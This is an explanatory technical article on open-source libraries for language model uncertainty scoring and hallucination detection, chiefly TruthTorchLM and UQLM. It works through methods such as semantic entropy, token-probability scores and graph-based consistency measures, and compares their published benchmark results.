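# Open-source toolkits for language model uncertainty and hallucination detection: TruthTorchLM, UQLM and others

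## What an uncertainty toolkit computes

An uncertainty toolkit for language models is a software library that estimates how likely a model's answer is to be wrong. The user supplies a question and a model. The library runs the model, often several times, and returns the answer with a confidence score, a number that rises with the predicted chance that the answer is correct. Most methods don't need a reference answer to check against, because users rarely have one when they ask a real question.

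Three open-source Python libraries gather such methods behind a common interface. The first was LM-Polygraph, which Ekaterina Fadeeva and colleagues presented in *LM-Polygraph* (2023). It is meant for researchers who want to compare methods on one benchmark, and for end users, who get a chat page with a confidence figure beside each answer. The project's larger follow-up, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024), came from researchers at MBZUAI (an AI university in Abu Dhabi), ETH Zurich and several other institutions. TruthTorchLM comes mainly from the University of Southern California and the bank Capital One. *TruthTorchLM* (Yaldiz, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a library for research on predicting truthfulness, and some of its more than 30 methods consult documents or web searches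 instead of measuring uncertainty. CVS Health, the American pharmacy and insurance company, developed UQLM. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source packages, dates its first release to 6 May 2025. *UQLM* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a tool for practitioners outside specialised AI research who want a score with little engineering work.

All three libraries offer semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers disagree in meaning, and P(True), the probability a model assigns to "true" when asked whether its own answer is true. The same method name does not guarantee the same number, though engineers who switch libraries and readers who compare published tables will probably assume it does. The name specifies the general method but not how many answers the library samples, how randomly it samples them, how it judges whether two answers agree, or, in a benchmark,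 who or what marks the answers right or wrong.

### Errors that show up as uncertainty

Papers define *hallucination* slightly differently. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for plausible falsehoods. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025), which gives the formulas behind UQLM, counts any nonfactual content, and Yaldiz and colleagues include logical errors. These differences matter less for a toolkit because its evaluations usually score answers as right or wrong.

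Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and run), for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, as Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

The disagreement is a clue that the answers may be unreliable, and it comes from how models generate text. A language model produces one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. When the training text clearly establishes a fact, most of the probability falls on one answer and repeated runs agree; otherwise, the probability spreads over many plausible answers. Birthdays are hard to predict because no pattern links a person to a date. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once,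 a model that has completed only its first stage of training should be expected to hallucinate on at least 20% of them. They argue that later training tends not to fix this because most benchmarks award a point for a lucky guess and nothing for "I don't know".

One can measure a spread-out distribution by running the prompt again to see whether the answer changes, or by checking whether any of the tokens the model chose had low probabilities. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use the term "confabulations" for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change them.

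Many errors are consistent rather than arbitrary. For example, a model may absorb a misconception from its training data and then repeat the same false answer with high probability. Farquhar and colleagues treat these errors as a different mechanism, which their method does not address. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) shows both types. On a medical exam question about a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease, Llama3-8B and its instruction-tuned version, Llama3-8B-Instruct, made the same mistake. When the researchers shuffled the answer options, Llama3-8B's choice changed, while Llama3-8B-Instruct kept choosing tetracycline, a drug with known risks in pregnancy. A consistency check would flag Llama3-8B's answer but pass Llama3-8B-Instruct's, which is arguably the more dangerous error.

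Ganesh and colleagues conclude from their wider experiments that detection techniques detect consistency rather than correctness. Their evidence only partly applies to the toolkits, because it comes from multiple-choice benchmarks and variations of the prompt, while the toolkits mostly resample free-form answers to one unchanged prompt. But the logic still applies fully, since a score that rises with agreement also rises when a model repeats the same false claim.

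### One question, step by step

Farquhar and colleagues give the example of asking a model what sotorasib, a cancer drug, targets. The correct answer is KRAS G12C, a mutant protein. A model may give that answer on one run and the wrong answer, KRAS G12D, on the next, even with identical instructions.

The library first sends the prompt to the model and keeps one answer, called the original response. The user sees this answer, and the score should predict whether it is correct. Suppose the answer is "KRAS G12C."

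For methods that measure consistency, the library then sends the same prompt several more times. It must use a temperature above zero for these samples. Temperature controls how random the model's choice of tokens is, and at zero the model picks the most likely token each time, so the repeats add almost no information. Bouchard and Chauhan drew 15 responses per question in their experiments but note that fewer are enough in practice. Suppose the library draws five: "KRAS G12C." again, "It targets KRAS G12C.", "The target is KRAS G12C.", "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12C." and "KRAS G12D."

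The libraries then compare the responses. The simplest test is whether two strings are identical. Only one of the five samples matches the original response exactly, so the exact match rate is 1/5, or 0.2. This suggests a very unsure model, although four of the five samples agree with the original in meaning. To compare meanings, the libraries use a natural language inference (NLI) model, which labels a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Two answers belong to the same semantic cluster if each entails the other. Here the original response and four samples form one cluster, and "KRAS G12D." forms another by itself.

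Semantic entropy turns the clusters into a number:

SE = −Σ P(C) ln P(C)

The sum runs over the clusters C, and P(C) is the share of answers in each. With shares of 5/6 and 1/6, the result is 0.45. For six answers, the result can range from 0, when all have the same meaning, to ln 6 (about 1.79), when all have different meanings. The same formula applied to distinct strings instead of clusters gives 1.56, nearly the maximum, because every rewording counts as a different answer.

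High semantic entropy (SE) means low confidence, so UQLM converts it to a confidence score using Bouchard and Chauhan's formula, 1 − SE / ln(m + 1), where m is the number of sampled responses. The score for the sotorasib question is 0.75. Exact match, a different method, gave 0.2 on the same six answers. Semantic entropy itself also depends on which answers are included. Bouchard and Chauhan count the original response among the clustered answers, while Farquhar and colleagues use only the samples and keep a separate low-temperature answer for grading. Using only the samples would raise the entropy in this example from 0.45 to 0.50.

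OATML, the Oxford group behind semantic entropy, estimates in its blog post *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that the method takes about ten times as much compute as a plain answer, counting both the extra samples and the comparisons.

A cheaper family of scores uses the original response alone and reads the probabilities of its tokens. The probability of the whole sequence y, given the prompt x, is the product of the probabilities of its n tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it:

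P(y | x) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If "KRAS G12C." consists of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36. A wordier answer of six tokens, with those same probabilities twice over, gets 0.13, although the model was no less sure at any point. The length-normalised form corrects for this by taking the geometric mean:

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

After length normalisation, both answers score 0.71. Farquhar and colleagues also normalise by length, but concede that the practice has little theoretical justification despite some empirical success. They use token probabilities in semantic entropy too, weighting each cluster by the probabilities of its answers instead of the number of answers, so "semantic entropy" can refer to at least two formulas.

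Most of these scores are not probabilities of being correct. The 0.75 above is a rescaled entropy, so three out of four answers with that score won't necessarily be right. TruthTorchLM, which calls its confidence scores truth values, includes some methods whose raw scores range from minus infinity to 0. Converting raw scores into probabilities of being correct requires calibration, and the dependable way to calibrate them uses a set of answers already checked for correctness.

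### Three levels of access

Which of these scores a user can compute depends on how much of the model they can access. With text-only access, the user sees only the model's answers, which is enough to compute exact match and semantic entropy by counting. Token-probability access adds the probabilities of the generated tokens. Internal-state access adds hidden activations or attention and requires open weights. An API-only model, which users can query only through its provider's service, never allows internal-state access and allows token-probability access only if the provider returns the probabilities.

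The libraries have conflicting labels for these levels.

| What the user can read | LM-Polygraph | TruthTorchLM | UQLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | black-box | black-box | black-box |
| Token probabilities as well | white-box | grey-box | white-box |
| Internal states as well | white-box | white-box | no category |

"White-box" has different meanings in different libraries. A white-box method in UQLM will run on an API-only model if the provider returns token probabilities, whereas a white-box method in TruthTorchLM will not run on any API-only model. For example, P(True) needs token probabilities in every library, but it is classed as white-box in LM-Polygraph and UQLM and as grey-box in TruthTorchLM.

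### From scores to a benchmark result

In everyday use, the procedure ends with the score, and the user blocks answers that fall below a chosen threshold or sends them to a person for review. To evaluate a method, a researcher must then grade the original response against a reference answer. The grader may be a string metric, another language model or a person. All three would accept "KRAS G12C." in the example. Had the original response been "It targets KRAS G12C.", a grader that requires identical strings would have marked this correct answer wrong, and the evaluation would have penalized a method for giving it high confidence.

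With grades and scores for many questions, the researcher computes a summary metric. The usual one is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. A useless score gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. LM-Polygraph and TruthTorchLM also report the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which measures how much the average quality of the remaining answers improves as one discards those with the lowest confidence. PRR is 0 for random discarding and 1 for perfect discarding. Across 30 combinations of task and model, Farquhar and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for entropy without the clustering. They infer that confabulations made up a large part of the errors of the models they tested, open-weight models from 2023 with up to 70 billion parameters.

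That share may not hold for larger models. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew 15 samples for each wrong answer and called the error self-consistent if every sample meant the same as the original. As models in the Qwen and Llama families grew, inconsistent errors became much rarer, while self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or rose slightly. For each combination of four models and two question collections, they then built one test set of correct answers and inconsistent errors, and another of correct answers and self-consistent errors. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the sets with inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on those with self-consistent errors.

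Part of that collapse follows from the definition, since an error that never varies has almost no entropy to measure. The fall in the scores for plain token probability, from 0.65–0.86 to 0.46–0.63, is more informative because that method uses no sampling. Classifiers that Tan and colleagues trained on the models' hidden states did better, but their scores also fell. So a published AUROC depends on the mix of errors in the test as well as on the method. With Llama 3.1 8B on the SciQ dataset of science questions, the same implementation of semantic entropy scored 0.88 when the test set contained one type of error and 0.46 when it contained another.

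## Methods and published results of TruthTorchLM

Semantic entropy is one of many interchangeable scorers in TruthTorchLM. Most of them come from separate research papers, each with its own code and test questions, and the library's main use is to compare them on the same answers. Duygu Nur Yaldiz and Yavuz Bakman, who lead the project, also invented two of the scorers, LARS and MARS. This matters when reading their benchmark because LARS comes first in much of it.

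### How the library scores an answer

Yaldiz and colleagues call each scorer a truth method. It is a Python object that scores an answer after the model has generated it, so it does not affect the answer. All truth methods inherit from one base class and have a `forward` function, which takes the generated tokens, the model and its tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) and returns the truth value. A researcher can add a method by writing a class with its own `forward`, without changing the rest of the library.

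Users mostly call one function, `generate_with_truth_value`. They give it the conversation so far, a list of truth methods and settings such as the temperature. They also pass either an open-weight model loaded through the Hugging Face library or the name of an API-only model, such as "gpt-4o". Requests to API-only models go through LiteLLM, a package that provides a single interface to many providers' services. The function generates a response, runs every method on the list and returns the response with one truth value per method.

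On their package page, Yaldiz and colleagues show how to ask a model for the capital of France and score its answer with LARS, plain token confidence and a method called self-detection in one call. The output also includes a normalised value for each method, but they warn that this value is meaningless until the user calibrates the method. A user who skips calibration could easily mistake it for a probability.

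TruthTorchLM first appeared on PyPI, the index from which most Python users install packages, on 7 January 2025 (PyPI, 2026). Releases came every few days at first, then stopped for eleven months after March 2025. The latest version listed there is 0.1.19, from 20 February 2026. The version matters because some updates changed how methods work. In version 0.1.5, Yaldiz and colleagues fixed bugs in P(True), in the evaluation code and in two other methods. Their changelog also lists later fixes to P(True) in 0.1.14 and to LARS in 0.1.15. P(True) scores from two early releases may therefore differ even for the same answer.

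### The catalogue

The package page for version 0.1.19 lists 25 methods, some of which are variants of one another. It omits ContextCheck, which was added in 0.1.15, according to the changelog. Every listed method is based on a paper that first appeared in 2024 or earlier. The table below covers the 18 methods that Yaldiz and colleagues chose as representative.

| Method | What it reads | Samples | Training labels | Documents |
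|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARS | Token probabilities | No | No | No |
| LARS | Token probabilities | No | Yes | No |
| SAR | Token probabilities | Yes | No | No |
| Semantic entropy | Token probabilities | Yes | No | No |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | No | No | No |
| SAPLMA | Internal states | No | Yes | No |
| INSIDE | Internal states | Yes | No | No |
| Attention score | Internal states | No | No | No |
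| Eccentricity | Text only | Yes | No | No |
| Matrix degree | Text only | Yes | No | No |
| Kernel language entropy | Text only | Yes | No | No |
| Directional entailment graph | Text only | Yes | No | No |
| Self-detection | Text only | Yes | No | No |
| Cross-examination | Text only | Yes | No | No |
| Multi-LLM collaboration | Text only | Yes | No | No |
| Verbalized confidence | Text only | No | No | No |
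| MiniCheck | Text only | No | No | Yes |
| Google search check | Text only | No | No | Yes |

The "no" for samples under P(True) doesn't apply to every version of the method. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2025) compares 19 methods, nearly all of which are also in the library. Its P(True) prompt shows the model several sampled answers as "brainstormed ideas" before asking whether the original response is true, so this version requires extra compute to generate those samples.

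*OpenHalDet* (2026), a more recent benchmark of hallucination detectors, uses several of the same methods as baselines and groups them by the same access levels. It also includes HaloScope, which trains a detector on hidden states using labels it generates itself. TruthTorchLM includes no such method, and its only trained probe, SAPLMA, needs answers already labeled right or wrong.

### Weighted and learned token scores

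Length normalisation gives every token the same weight. Bakman, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *MARS*, object that some tokens matter far more than others. Asked which planet is known as the Red Planet, a model may answer "Mars is the Red Planet", where only "Mars" answers the question. MARS therefore raises each token's probability to its own power:

score = p₁^w₁ × p₂^w₂ × … × p_L^w_L, with w_l = 1/(2L) + u_l/2

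Here L is the number of tokens and u_l is the importance of token l. The importances add up to 1. Half of each weight comes from length normalisation and half from meaning.

Suppose the answer has five tokens, and the model gave "Mars" a probability of 0.5 and each of the others 0.95. The length-normalised score is 0.84. If "Mars" has an importance of 0.9 and the other four tokens share the remaining 0.1, MARS gives a lower score of 0.67 because it puts more weight on the low probability of "Mars".

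To measure importance, Bakman, Tao and colleagues remove one phrase at a time and compare the shortened answer with the full one, using a separate model built to judge whether two answers to a question are equivalent. A phrase is important if the two answers no longer match without it. The next step magnifies the differences, so a phrase whose raw importance is 0.05 higher than another's gets about 150 times the weight. Since one comparison per phrase is slow, the researchers trained a network with 110 million parameters to find the phrases and estimate their importance in a single pass. MARS users need no labels of their own, but they depend on this helper model.

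SAR applies a similar weighting to both tokens and whole responses. Its token-level part, TokenSAR, gives more weight to tokens that contribute more to the meaning. Its response-level part, SentSAR, compares the sampled responses with one another and gives more weight to those that resemble the rest. SentSAR is close to semantic entropy, but it allows two responses to be partly similar, while semantic entropy places them either in the same cluster or in different ones.

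LARS uses a learned scoring function instead of a hand-written formula. In *Do Not Design, Learn*, Yaldiz, Bakman and colleagues (2024) give the example answer "The tallest building in the world might be Burj Khalifa with its lovely sight." The model may have given both "might" and "Burj Khalifa" high probabilities, but "might" expresses doubt, which no weighted average of probabilities can detect. They also found that Llama-2-7B assigned higher probabilities to dates than to people's names, although it was about equally accurate on both.

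LARS uses a small language model, RoBERTa, with 125 million parameters, to score answers. The model's input is the question followed by the answer's tokens, each followed by a code for the range in which its probability falls. The model is trained on questions with several answers each to predict whether GPT-3.5-turbo marked an answer as correct or incorrect. On TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, LARS reached an AUROC of 0.851 with Llama-2-7B. A version trained on the text alone reached 0.750 and one trained on the probabilities alone reached 0.721, so the gain comes from combining the two.

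### Scores from inside the model

SAPLMA is a small neural network that predicts whether a model's answer is true. Its input is the model's hidden activations, the numbers the model computes internally for each token, taken at the answer's last token. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues changed the original method by putting the question before the answer, which improved the results, and by using activations from the last layer, because they found no significant differences among the late layers.

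INSIDE needs no labels. In the same study, it takes the last-token activations of five sampled responses from a middle layer, computes their covariance matrix and averages the logarithms of its eigenvalues. This average should be higher when the responses vary more in meaning, because their activations are then more spread out. Semantic entropy uses the same idea but compares responses with an NLI model instead of the model's own representations. The original INSIDE also modifies activations during generation. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues omit this step, which would fit poorly in a library whose methods are not supposed to alter generation.

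The attention score uses attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on itself and on earlier tokens. For each attention head (one of the parallel units that compute these weights), the method takes the log-determinant of the weight matrix. Because tokens cannot draw on later ones, the matrix is triangular, so its log-determinant is the sum of the logarithms of its diagonal entries, which are the weights that tokens place on themselves. The method takes little computation because it needs only the original response, but it requires choosing a layer. The recommended layer for Llama-3-8B is the 23rd.

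### Graphs of agreement

Several text-only methods use an NLI model to measure the similarity between every pair of sampled responses, giving a matrix W. W describes a graph whose nodes are the responses, with stronger links between those that agree. The methods differ in how they summarise W.

Matrix degree is the simplest. Take the five samples from the sotorasib example, four meaning KRAS G12C and one meaning KRAS G12D, and suppose that similarity is 1 for responses that agree (including a response with itself) and 0 otherwise. The degree of a response is the sum of its row in W: 4 for each of the four, 1 for the odd one out. The uncertainty score is

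trace(mI − D) / m²

where m is the number of responses, I is the identity matrix and D has the degrees on its diagonal. This is the average dissimilarity over all pairs, here 8/25, or 0.32.

The library also has a confidence version of matrix degree, which divides the degree of one response by m. It gives 0.8 to "KRAS G12C." and 0.2 to "KRAS G12D." The uncertainty version, like semantic entropy, gives the question a single score whichever answer the user sees, so it can't separate good answers from bad ones when the samples disagree.

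Eccentricity uses the graph's Laplacian, a matrix derived from W whose eigenvectors can be used to find groups of connected points. The eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues give each response coordinates, and the score measures how far the responses lie from their common centre. A related method sums max(0, 1 − λ) over the Laplacian's eigenvalues λ. In the example the sum is 2, the number of clusters, but with graded similarities it can fall between whole numbers.

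Kernel language entropy turns the graph Laplacian L into a heat kernel, K = e^(−tL), where t sets how far similarity spreads through the graph. It then rescales K and computes −Tr[K log K], a matrix entropy from quantum physics. This lets near-synonyms and loosely related answers count as partly different, whereas semantic entropy assigns each response to one cluster. The directional entailment graph preserves the direction of entailment, which symmetric similarity discards. For example, "She was born in Paris" entails "She was born in France", but not the reverse.

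### Further questions and outside evidence

The questioning methods ask a language model for output beyond its original answer. Verbalized confidence asks the model to rate its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100. In self-detection, the model paraphrases the question five times and answers each version, and the method computes the entropy of the resulting clusters of answers. This can reveal that an answer depends on the question's wording, which resampling the same prompt would miss. In cross-examination, one model asks another follow-up questions about its answer, and contradictions in the replies are treated as evidence against that answer. Multi-LLM collaboration consults other models to find gaps in the first model's knowledge.

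MiniCheck compares the answer with documents that the user supplies, and Google search check looks for evidence on the web. Unlike consistency methods, they can in principle catch a false claim that a model repeats every time. But they can fail, for instance, when the right document is missing or the search finds nothing useful.

### The 2025 evaluation

Yaldiz and colleagues tested 16 of the 18 methods in the table, leaving out matrix degree and MiniCheck. They used 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 from GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, plus 50 prompts from FactScore-Bio, which ask for biographies of people with Wikipedia pages. The answers came from the open-weight model LLaMA-3-8B and the API-only model GPT-4o-mini. For the two sets of short questions, a language model compared each answer with a reference and marked it right or wrong. These are the AUROC values,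 with dashes where the paper has no result:

| Method | TriviaQA, LLaMA-3-8B | GSM8K, LLaMA-3-8B | TriviaQA, GPT-4o-mini | GSM8K, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LARS | 0.861 | 0.834 | 0.852 | 0.840 |
| SAPLMA | 0.850 | 0.815 | – | – |
| Eccentricity | 0.809 | 0.703 | 0.817 | 0.754 |
| SAR | 0.804 | 0.768 | 0.835 | 0.764 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.799 | 0.699 | 0.813 | 0.735 |
| Kernel language entropy | 0.792 | 0.662 | 0.820 | 0.706 |
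| Self-detection | 0.780 | 0.556 | 0.799 | 0.736 |
| MARS | 0.763 | 0.730 | 0.792 | 0.735 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.759 | 0.579 | 0.836 | 0.652 |
| Directional entailment graph | 0.745 | 0.731 | 0.778 | 0.736 |
| P(True) | 0.727 | 0.654 | 0.772 | 0.833 |
| INSIDE | 0.711 | 0.689 | – | – |
| Google search check | 0.672 | – | 0.779 | – |
| Cross-examination | 0.664 | 0.585 | 0.718 | 0.768 |
| Multi-LLM collaboration | 0.632 | 0.689 | 0.778 | 0.933 |
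| Attention score | 0.523 | 0.503 | – | – |

Many of these gaps are too small to mean much. If 300 of 1,000 answers are wrong, an AUROC near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.014. Comparisons between methods are somewhat more precise because all methods score the same answers, but the order of eccentricity, SAR, semantic entropy and kernel language entropy on TriviaQA with LLaMA could easily change with a new set of questions. The order also depends on the metric: Yaldiz and colleagues call SAR the best untrained method in this setting, which is true for PRR (0.679, against 0.652 for semantic entropy and 0.645 for eccentricity), but eccentricity is slightly ahead on AUROC.

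More access to a model does not guarantee a better score. The attention score, which requires the weights, is close to chance on both sets of short questions, while eccentricity, which needs only text, does about as well as semantic entropy. Verbalized confidence requires one extra question and does about as well as SAR on trivia with GPT-4o-mini, but it is poor at maths with either model. Google search check does worse than semantic entropy on trivia, so access to evidence did not make up for problems in finding or using it.

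The highest figure in the table is 0.933, for multi-LLM collaboration on maths with GPT-4o-mini, with a PRR of 0.879. The same method got only 0.689 on LLaMA's maths answers. If the other models exposed GPT-4o-mini's wrong answers simply by solving the problems again, the method should have worked on LLaMA's answers too. Until someone explains the difference, the 0.933 is weak evidence that the method would do as well with another model.

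The biographies were harder for nearly every method. The library split them into separate claims, 1,764 for LLaMA and 1,290 for GPT-4o-mini, and an automated procedure labelled the claims with the help of Google searches. AUROC ranged from 0.635 to 0.717 across both models. Verbalized confidence had the highest AUROC on both, with 0.698 and 0.717. The claims come from biographies of only 50 people, so they are far from independent, and the results are less precise than they would be with the same number of independent claims.

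### What the trained methods' lead shows

With LLaMA, LARS and SAPLMA are the top two methods on both short-answer test sets, GSM8K and TriviaQA, by a margin too large to be due to chance. On TriviaQA, LARS has a PRR of 0.783, against 0.652 for semantic entropy. In the 2025 study of 19 methods, Bakman and colleagues trained LARS on 18,000 examples from GSM8K, TriviaQA and Natural Questions (another question collection), and SAPLMA on 13,000 from the first two. The library's evaluation probably used the same versions. If so, both methods had an advantage over the others because they were trained on examples from the two test collections, though presumably on different questions.

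They had no such training for the biographies, where they no longer led. LARS scored 0.677 with LLaMA, slightly below semantic entropy, and ranked second to last with GPT-4o-mini.

A fairer test is to train on one dataset and evaluate on another, as *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) recommends for all detectors. Yaldiz and colleagues did this in the original LARS paper. With Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, LARS had an AUROC of 0.836 after training on GSM8K and 0.684 after training on trivia and Natural Questions. MARS and TokenSAR, with no training on either, got 0.713 and 0.719. For the other four models in that test, LARS trained on trivia and Natural Questions roughly tied with the best untrained formula. It transferred well to WebQuestions, a third collection of factual questions, where its AUROC with Llama-3-8B was 0.713, compared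 with 0.656 for TokenSAR.

The lead held by LARS and SAPLMA shows that labelled examples of the right kind of question are valuable. On TriviaQA, 1,000 labelled questions were enough for LARS to beat the best untrained formula, and a company that answers the same type of question all day could collect that many. The lead does not show that either method has learned to recognise truth in general, and someone who downloads LARS to check legal or medical answers has no good reason to expect a score of 0.86.

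*PARALLAX* (2026), which evaluated 22 detection methods on 12 models, reports weaker results for detectors that read hidden states. On datasets of prewritten text that the model only processed, some methods scored 0.85 to 1.00 by exploiting artefacts of how the dataset was built, then fell to near chance once the researchers removed those artefacts. TruthTorchLM's evaluation avoids this problem because the models wrote the answers themselves. However, all 22 methods in *PARALLAX* scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, a dataset for detecting hallucinations in answers based on retrieved documents.

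Results for the same method also vary between the group's own papers. On TriviaQA with Llama-3-8B, SAPLMA had an AUROC of 0.736 in the LARS paper and 0.850 in the TruthTorchLM paper, so LARS's lead over it shrank from 0.136 to 0.011. P(True) fell from 0.842 to 0.727, and this drop of 0.115 is larger than the gap between most neighbouring methods in the table. The changes to SAPLMA's input and layer may account for much of its rise. Possible causes of P(True)'s fall include the choice of questions, the grader, the sampled ideas in the prompt and the bug fixes, but their effects can't be separated using the published figures.

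### From a ranking to a decision

Blocking answers requires a threshold as well as a good ranking, and Bakman and colleagues found that thresholds often work poorly on a new kind of question. They set thresholds on one dataset to catch a target share of wrong answers, then measured the share actually caught on TriviaQA. With GPT-4o-mini, LARS missed the target by an average of 5 percentage points when the threshold came from other TriviaQA questions and by 29 points when it came from GSM8K. The errors for semantic entropy were 6 and 4.5 points. Only semantic entropy, MARS and eccentricity stayed reliable across all the combinations tested, an advantage that the AUROC table doesn't show.

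Many methods also became less accurate when Bakman and colleagues added an instruction to answer confidently and without hesitation, especially those that use token probabilities with GPT-4o-mini. Methods that compare sampled responses were less affected. Typos and earlier conversation did little harm to most methods. A company chatbot's system prompt could well contain a similar request for confidence, so it makes sense to test a scorer with that prompt in place.

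TruthTorchLM can run many methods in one call, so users can combine their scores. Bakman and colleagues used 100 questions to put the scores on a common scale, then averaged them. For GPT-4o-mini on TriviaQA, the average reached a PRR of 0.83, compared with 0.77 for the best single method. For LLaMA on GSM8K, however, the average scored 0.62 and the best single method 0.72, while a linear model trained on the 100 labelled answers scored 0.73. Averaging works when most of the methods perform reasonably well, and many did not on maths. Running all the methods also takes far more computation than running one. Yaldiz and colleagues advise users to rule out the methods that their model access, data or budget won't allow, and to benchmark the rest on their own task before combining any.

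That advice matters more because LLaMA-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024, and several generations of stronger models have followed. Newer models may make different errors. If a larger share of their errors are consistent, as Tan and colleagues found for larger models, the sampling methods in the table could do worse on a current model than their 2025 scores suggest. The ranking of the methods could also change.

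## Scorers and published results of UQLM

UQLM uses only what a chat interface returns, so none of its scorers use hidden states or attention, even when the user has the model's weights. This design lets it run on almost any chat model with very little code. Bouchard and colleagues built it on LangChain, a Python package that provides the same commands for many companies' chat models. It works with API-only models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and with open-weight models such as Llama 3 or Qwen running on the user's own machine.

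### The interface

Each family of scorers has its own class: `BlackBoxUQ` for consistency, `WhiteBoxUQ` for token probabilities, `LLMPanel` for judges and `UQEnsemble` for combinations. Two more classes handle long answers and generated code. The user creates an object from a LangChain model and a list of scorer names, then passes a list of prompts to its `generate_and_score` method. For each prompt, the method generates an original response and any samples the scorers need, then returns the original response with its confidence scores. Users who already have responses can call `score` instead, but consistency scorers still need several responses to each prompt.

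With `use_best=True`, UQLM groups the responses by meaning and returns the most common response from the most probable group, which may not be the original answer. If the original answer to the sotorasib question had been "KRAS G12D" while most of the samples named G12C, the user would see a G12C answer. This probably prevents some errors, but evaluations that use this option have to grade the returned answer rather than the original.

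All UQLM scores run from 0 to 1, with higher values meaning more confidence. Bouchard and Chauhan rescaled some published measures to fit this range and left out others, such as perplexity, which has no upper limit. The shared scale makes scores easy to average, but they aren't interchangeable. The original response in the sotorasib example scores 0.2 on exact match, 0.5 on the probability of its least likely token and 0.75 on semantic entropy. With a threshold of 0.6, the response would pass only on semantic entropy.

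The current release is 0.6.8, whose signature PyPI verified on 8 November 2026. The catalogue has grown quickly. In August 2025 Bouchard and Chauhan defined two token-probability scorers in the companion paper, and the package page now lists eleven. These are the scorers for short answers that Bouchard and Chauhan list for version 0.6.8:

| Family | Scorers | Token probabilities | Extra model calls per question |
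|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Exact match rate, non-contradiction probability, entailment probability, discrete semantic entropy, number of semantic sets, BERTScore, cosine similarity | No | Several |
| Token probability, one generation | Sequence probability, length-normalised sequence probability, minimum token probability, probability margin, mean and minimum top-K token negentropy | Yes | None |
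| Token probability, several generations | Monte Carlo sequence probability, semantic entropy, semantic density, CoCoA | Yes | Several |
| Self-reflection | P(True) | Yes | One |
| LLM judges | Categorical, continuous and Likert judges, alone or in a panel | No | One per judge |
| Ensembles | BS Detector, tuned weighted average | Depends on the parts | Depends on the parts |

The single-generation scorers need no extra model calls because the provider returns the token probabilities with the answer. However, some LangChain connectors don't pass these probabilities on, so people who use them can't run any of the eleven token-probability scorers, even with an open-weight model.

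### Exact match and token margins

Exact match rate is the share of samples identical to the original response. It suits questions whose answer has one fixed form, such as a number or the letter of a multiple-choice option. With longer answers, rephrasing alone lowers the score, which wrongly suggests uncertainty, as with the 0.2 in the sotorasib example. The other consistency scorers measure similarity in meaning instead.

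The single-generation scorers differ in what they read at each token. Length-normalised probability uses only the probability of the token the model chose. Probability margin also looks at the runner-up: it takes the gap between the two most likely tokens at each position and averages the gaps. Top-K token negentropy looks at the K most likely tokens, computes the entropy H of their probabilities and turns it into a confidence:

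negentropy = 1 − H / ln K, with H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Top-K token negentropy equals 1 when one token has all the probability and 0 when the K tokens are equally likely. APIs usually return only a few alternatives per token, so the score uses the top K tokens instead of the whole vocabulary. UQLM offers both the mean over all positions and the minimum, which is the score at the most uncertain position.

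Suppose the three tokens of "KRAS G12C." have these leading candidates:

| Position | Most likely | Second | Third | Margin | Negentropy, K = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

The probability margin is 0.55, the mean negentropy 0.40 and the minimum negentropy 0.14. At the third position the model splits its probability almost evenly between two tokens, perhaps the ones that separate G12C from G12D. If the other half of the probability had been spread over hundreds of tokens, none above 0.05, the margin there would have been at least 0.45, but the chosen token's probability would still be 0.5. The margin therefore distinguishes one strong alternative from many weak ones, which token probability alone can't do. All of these scorers share a weakness, which is that the alternative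 token may only begin a different wording of the same answer.

### Scorers that combine samples and probabilities

Semantic density, which Xin Qiu and Risto Miikkulainen proposed in 2024, measures how much of the model's probability lies near the original response in meaning. It is a weighted average over the samples:

SD = Σ qⱼkⱼ / Σ qⱼ

Here qⱼ is the length-normalised probability of sample j, and kⱼ is its similarity to the original response. The similarity is an NLI model's probability of entailment plus half its probability of "neutral", so it ranges from 0 for full contradiction to 1 for full entailment.

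If each of the four samples naming G12C in the sotorasib example has a probability of 0.7 and the one naming G12D has 0.4, the semantic density of "KRAS G12C." is 2.8 / 3.2, or 0.875. If the model's original response had been "KRAS G12D.", its semantic density with the same samples would have been 0.4 / 3.2, or 0.125.

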